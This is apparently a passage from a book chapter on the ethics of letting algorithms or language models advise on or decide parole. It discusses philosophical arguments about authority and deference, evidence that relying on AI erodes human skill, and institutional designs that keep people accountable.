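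*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas between helping oneself and helping others. In one study, participants first saw a language model give either sensible or inappropriate advice. The quality of that advice made no difference to how much the model's later advice persuaded them. In another, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, though absurd reasons seemed to put people off. So people apparently do filter moral advice, but only coarsely. A board that asked a model to set a and b might find almost any moderate answer convincing.

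### What makes it the boss?

A machine that was right about values would still need the authority to decide. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund granted that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denied that this gives them any right to rule. He called the inference the expert/boss fallacy and answered the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, your neighbour may know what you should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to choose your dinner.

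Estlund argues that a claim to authority must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. People can reasonably disagree about who is wise, so nobody can claim authority over all of them on the grounds of wisdom. This objection applies better to a machine's value judgments than to its forecasts. If anyone can check how often the system correctly predicted reoffending, a person who refuses to consider that record isn't being very reasonable.

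Some philosophers reply that good results can justify authority. Raz, who gave the arbitrator argument for preemption, held that someone has legitimate authority over you if you would better follow the reasons that apply to you by obeying that person than by deciding for yourself. That is why a pilot should obey an air traffic controller. Richard Arneson goes further, arguing that only good results can give anyone a right to power over others, so power should go wherever it does the most good. If a machine would free more harmless men and prevent more assaults, that is a serious reason to let it decide.

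It is more serious because Estlund's question applies to the board too. The members have power over the prisoner because a legislature created the board and an official appointed them, not because they are wise or because he agreed to it. A legislature could also by law give the decision to a machine, and Estlund's argument doesn't show that it must not.

So Estlund is right that "more likely to be right" doesn't imply "in charge", and Arneson may be right that better results are a reason to put someone in charge. The official can use Arneson's argument, but he would have to show that the results are better, which again depends on a and b. He would also have to persuade the legislature, because a parole board can't give away a power the law has assigned to it.

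Raz himself limited when people should defer, since on some questions, such as whom to marry, it matters more that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. A parole board member can't claim this exception, because she is deciding about someone else's life. Citizens have a better claim to it when they decide together how much risk to accept for the sake of other people's freedom.

### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

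Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought people should make some decisions themselves, no matter how well machines performed. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. He was shocked that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy.

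In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum attacked a question he attributed to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence": what do judges know that we cannot tell a computer? Weizenbaum thought that people know a great deal from having bodies, growing up in families and being treated as human by others, and that no computer could learn this in the same way. He conceded that computers could make judicial decisions, and that some might even be correct, but argued that they would make them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

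McCarthy replied in a review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976). He stood by his question as long as it asked what we could never tell a computer, even eventually, and especially if it was limited to what one person can reliably teach another. He also objected that vehement and vague moralising invites abuse by the authorities, because nobody can tell in advance what it forbids.

McCarthy's condition about teaching is a good one. If experienced judges can't pass on some knowledge even to other judges, we may wonder whether they have it, and the example of the Pennsylvania interviewers suggests that people can feel they have such knowledge when they don't. But Weizenbaum's main claim was about what computers ought to do, and showing that a computer could know everything a judge knows doesn't answer it.

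His claim is too strong. If the law tells a board to consider a man's offence and his conduct in prison, a formula that adds up those two facts doesn't rest on a basis that nobody should accept. His claim is more persuasive about a model whose grounds nobody can state, because people can't accept a basis for keeping a man in prison if they don't know what it is.

### Sound decisions that add up badly

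Thomas A. Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, supposes in *The Death of Judgment?* (2026) that the machine's advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgement, and accepts that deferring to it is often rational. But he argues that repeated deference over a career may wear away the abilities people need to keep any meaningful control. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) outlines his argument.

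Institutions can speed up the drift toward deferring to machines by requiring an explanation only from people who depart from the machine's recommendation. A board member with forty files to finish by Friday will notice that disagreeing means writing a page instead of just signing.

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1784 that people remain immature when they lack the courage to think without someone else's guidance. Smith says this doesn't describe the problem, because the people in his example aren't timid. Each of their decisions was sound, so urging them to be braver won't help. Altman had the same worry when he said that handing over a decision might be right in any individual case.

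The previous chapter's invented figures show what a board would lose. When a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time disagrees with a member who is right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that the machine is right falls to 79 per cent. Suppose that after years of deferring she is right only 60 per cent of the time. Her disagreement now brings the figure down only to:

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86

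If her accuracy falls to 50 per cent, her disagreement changes nothing. Ignoring her would then be more rational than ever, but the machine would have no human check.

Everyone else may be worse off too. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, cites a 2026 paper in which the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar describe a "knowledge collapse". In their account, people rely on automated recommendations instead of developing their own understanding, and society becomes less able to produce new knowledge. This could happen under certain assumptions, but nobody has observed it yet.

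Smith separates decisions about one's own affairs from decisions about other people. Someone choosing his own investments can decide how much he values taking part in the decision. A judge can't base her participation on how much she values it, because the person in front of her has a claim to a decision by an office that can answer for it. So Smith thinks a judge may use a machine's analysis, but she must adopt it and not merely sign it. For a parole board, this would presumably mean that a member can tell the prisoner why he is staying in prison and respond to his objections, rather than just report what the system said.

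This is a better basis for the member's conviction about unexplained imprisonment than any appeal to her own dignity. But if the claim is the prisoner's, perhaps he can waive it, which Smith's supporters may not like. Laqueur and Copus estimated that New York could release far more people without raising the arrest rate, and a harmless prisoner might well prefer an accurate machine to a board that gives him reasons for its mistaken decisions. Victims and the public also have an interest in the reasons, so his consent would matter but might not be enough.

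Smith also warns about systems that only prepare the file. Suppose a language model condenses 400 pages into two and leaves out the brother's offer of a home. The members may reason well about the two pages, but a later check of how their decisions turned out wouldn't reveal the omission, because nobody would know to ask about the offer. So a clerk who checks the model's work should also look for what it left out.

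### Practical wisdom and epistemic heed

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman raised a related worry in *AI and Phronesis* (2022). *Phronesis* is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act well on it. Aristotle thought that people acquire it only through practice and that using it is part of a good human life. Eisikovits and Feldman fear that if machines take over decisions such as hiring and sentencing, people will practise less and so become less wise, even if every decision the machines make is fair.

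Eisikovits and Feldman acknowledge a powerful objection. Human judgement has hurt many people, and it seems callous to let it go on hurting them so that judges can keep in practice. They answer that people value their ability to judge as well as good outcomes, and that a society should at least discuss giving up some of that ability for better outcomes before doing so. That seems reasonable for decisions people make about their own lives. It is much less convincing for a parole board, because prisoners would be harmed so that board members could keep in practice.

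Two philosophers in Taiwan have tried to avoid the trade with a principle they call "epistemic heed". They imagine a perfect superintelligence and suggest that people should use their own reason as fully as they can while paying close attention to what it advises. Someone following the principle would:

1. Form a judgement of her own.
2. Find out what the machine concluded and why.
3. Compare the two and try to explain any difference.
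4. Decide, leaning towards the machine where it is clearly better placed.

If the machine is always right, the extra effort can't improve the answer. Defenders of the principle can reply that people also go for walks when a car would get them there sooner. But taking longer to decide whether to release someone can keep that person in a cell, and going for a walk doesn't harm anyone else in that way.

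Heed has a more practical use when the machine is fallible, because a member who has already formed a view can notice when something is missing from the file. But it requires truthful explanations from the machine, and language models' explanations don't always reflect what produced their answers. It also leaves the weighing to people, who in experiments often did worse than if they had copied the better source. A person can heed a machine and still make the final decision, or heed one that has already decided, so the principle doesn't settle who should be in charge.

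Yang (2026) is more hopeful in *Against Moral Deference*. He argues that a machine without properly formed emotions can't fully grasp what matters morally, and so can't bear responsibility for what it does. He concludes that people will have to stay involved, and that working with such machines might even make them wiser. But a person can be formally responsible for a decision and still stop thinking, like the person who signs in the situation Smith describes.

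### Whether people really lose the skill

Smith, Eisikovits and Feldman all predict that people who rely on machines will get worse at judging without them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the procedure.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study measured how often 19 experienced doctors, working without the software, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

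| | Colonoscopies without AI | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Three months after | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the doctors had kept up their earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured differences.

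This is worrying, but doctors and patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so the patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, or something else may have changed at the centres. Three months is also a short time for 19 experienced doctors to lose a skill, so the drop may reflect a lapse of attention that they could quickly correct. The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* also describes the evidence as scarce, and notes that recent studies of everyday practice cast doubt on whether the software helps doctors find more growths.

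A little evidence points the other way. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and reported that those who had trained with the software later did better colonoscopies. Six doctors are far too few to settle anything, since one gifted trainee could produce the difference. But it's plausible that beginners learn where to look from a marker on the screen, while experts rely on it and search less carefully themselves.

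Experiments in other fields suggest that much depends on which tasks the machine leaves to people. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where they were without a map display. Those who stayed engaged while the automation was flying tended to do better.

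In a randomised experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more problems correctly. But when they then took an exam without the chatbot, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The experiment concerns learning a skill rather than losing one, but its design is stronger than that of the Polish study.

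Parole boards may have less skill to lose than doctors who perform colonoscopies. The Pennsylvania interviewers' ratings predicted almost nothing, so a board like theirs could not get much worse at forecasting. But its members could lose the habit of reading the file, the ability to spot a fact like a broken leg, and practice at explaining a decision to the prisoner. If they write down their forecasts before they see the system's, they keep some practice and create a record that would show whether they are getting worse.

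### When the machine advises

There are options between letting a machine decide and giving it no role. In the most limited of these, the machine gives a forecast and people decide. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took roughly this approach in 2016, when it let judges consider scores from COMPAS but not use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

This arrangement requires people to actually make the decisions. They have to set and state the threshold themselves, and they need time to read the file. They should also have to give reasons whether or not they agree with the machine, which removes the incentive to simply approve its answer.

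They also need some idea of what the forecast depends on. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, argues that anyone who decides responsibly with AI is obliged to evaluate the reasons for acting on its output. She imagines someone who is deciding whether to take an animal home and knows only that a program with a high success rate has classified it as a dog. The program tells wolves from dogs by whether there is snow in the picture, so its success rate would mean little for a wolf photographed on grass. A board member can't be expected to discover something like this alone during a hearing, so somebody has to test the system beforehand and tell her what they found.

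Advice can also become a decision without anyone intending it. In December 2023 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A ministry that calls its system advisory should count how often the board departs from the system's advice. If the board almost never does, the system may be excellent, or the members may have stopped using their own judgment. Only the members' earlier written forecasts would show which.

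### When the machine decides unless someone overrules it

Here the forecast takes effect automatically, and people step in only in some cases. Since no member chooses a threshold for each prisoner, the law has to set one, and the legislature has to defend it.

Reviewers need information the system didn't have and the power to change its decisions. Their overrides must also be right often enough to be worth making. In the earlier invented example, this meant that at least 30 per cent of overrides had to be in truly unusual cases. Reviewers who see only disputed cases will get little practice with ordinary ones, so they should judge a regular sample without seeing the machine's answer.

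Prisoners whom the system keeps in prison will appeal, but those it releases won't. If reviewers see only appeals, they can correct wrongful detentions but not wrongful releases, so more people will go free than the legislature intended when it set the threshold. The legislature may accept that, but it should know that this will happen. To catch both kinds of mistake, reviewers would have to check some releases before they take effect.

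### When the machine decides

If no one could overrule the machine, it would keep a paralysed burglar in prison unless its rule already covered his case. A machine should therefore decide alone only if it has a strong record on the same kind of case, exceptions are written in advance, and somebody can detect and reverse its mistakes. An office should also be accountable for the rule, because no one is accountable for the individual decision.

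These conditions can be met. Many countries already release some prisoners automatically after a fixed share of their sentence. Nobody judges whether each prisoner is ready, but prisoners can calculate their own release dates, courts can correct mistakes in those dates, and voters can blame the legislature for the rule. A published scoring rule based on age, offence and earlier convictions could work in much the same way. A language model would not meet the conditions if nobody could state the grounds for its answer, because a court could review only the answer itself.

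A legislature could also let the system approve releases but leave refusals to people. The system might release anyone whose risk falls below a published threshold, while every other prisoner gets a hearing before a board that can still release him. The board could then spend its time on the prisoners who might be kept in prison and are owed reasons. The system would still release some people it shouldn't, putting the public at risk, so the legislature would have to set the threshold low enough to defend to the victims.
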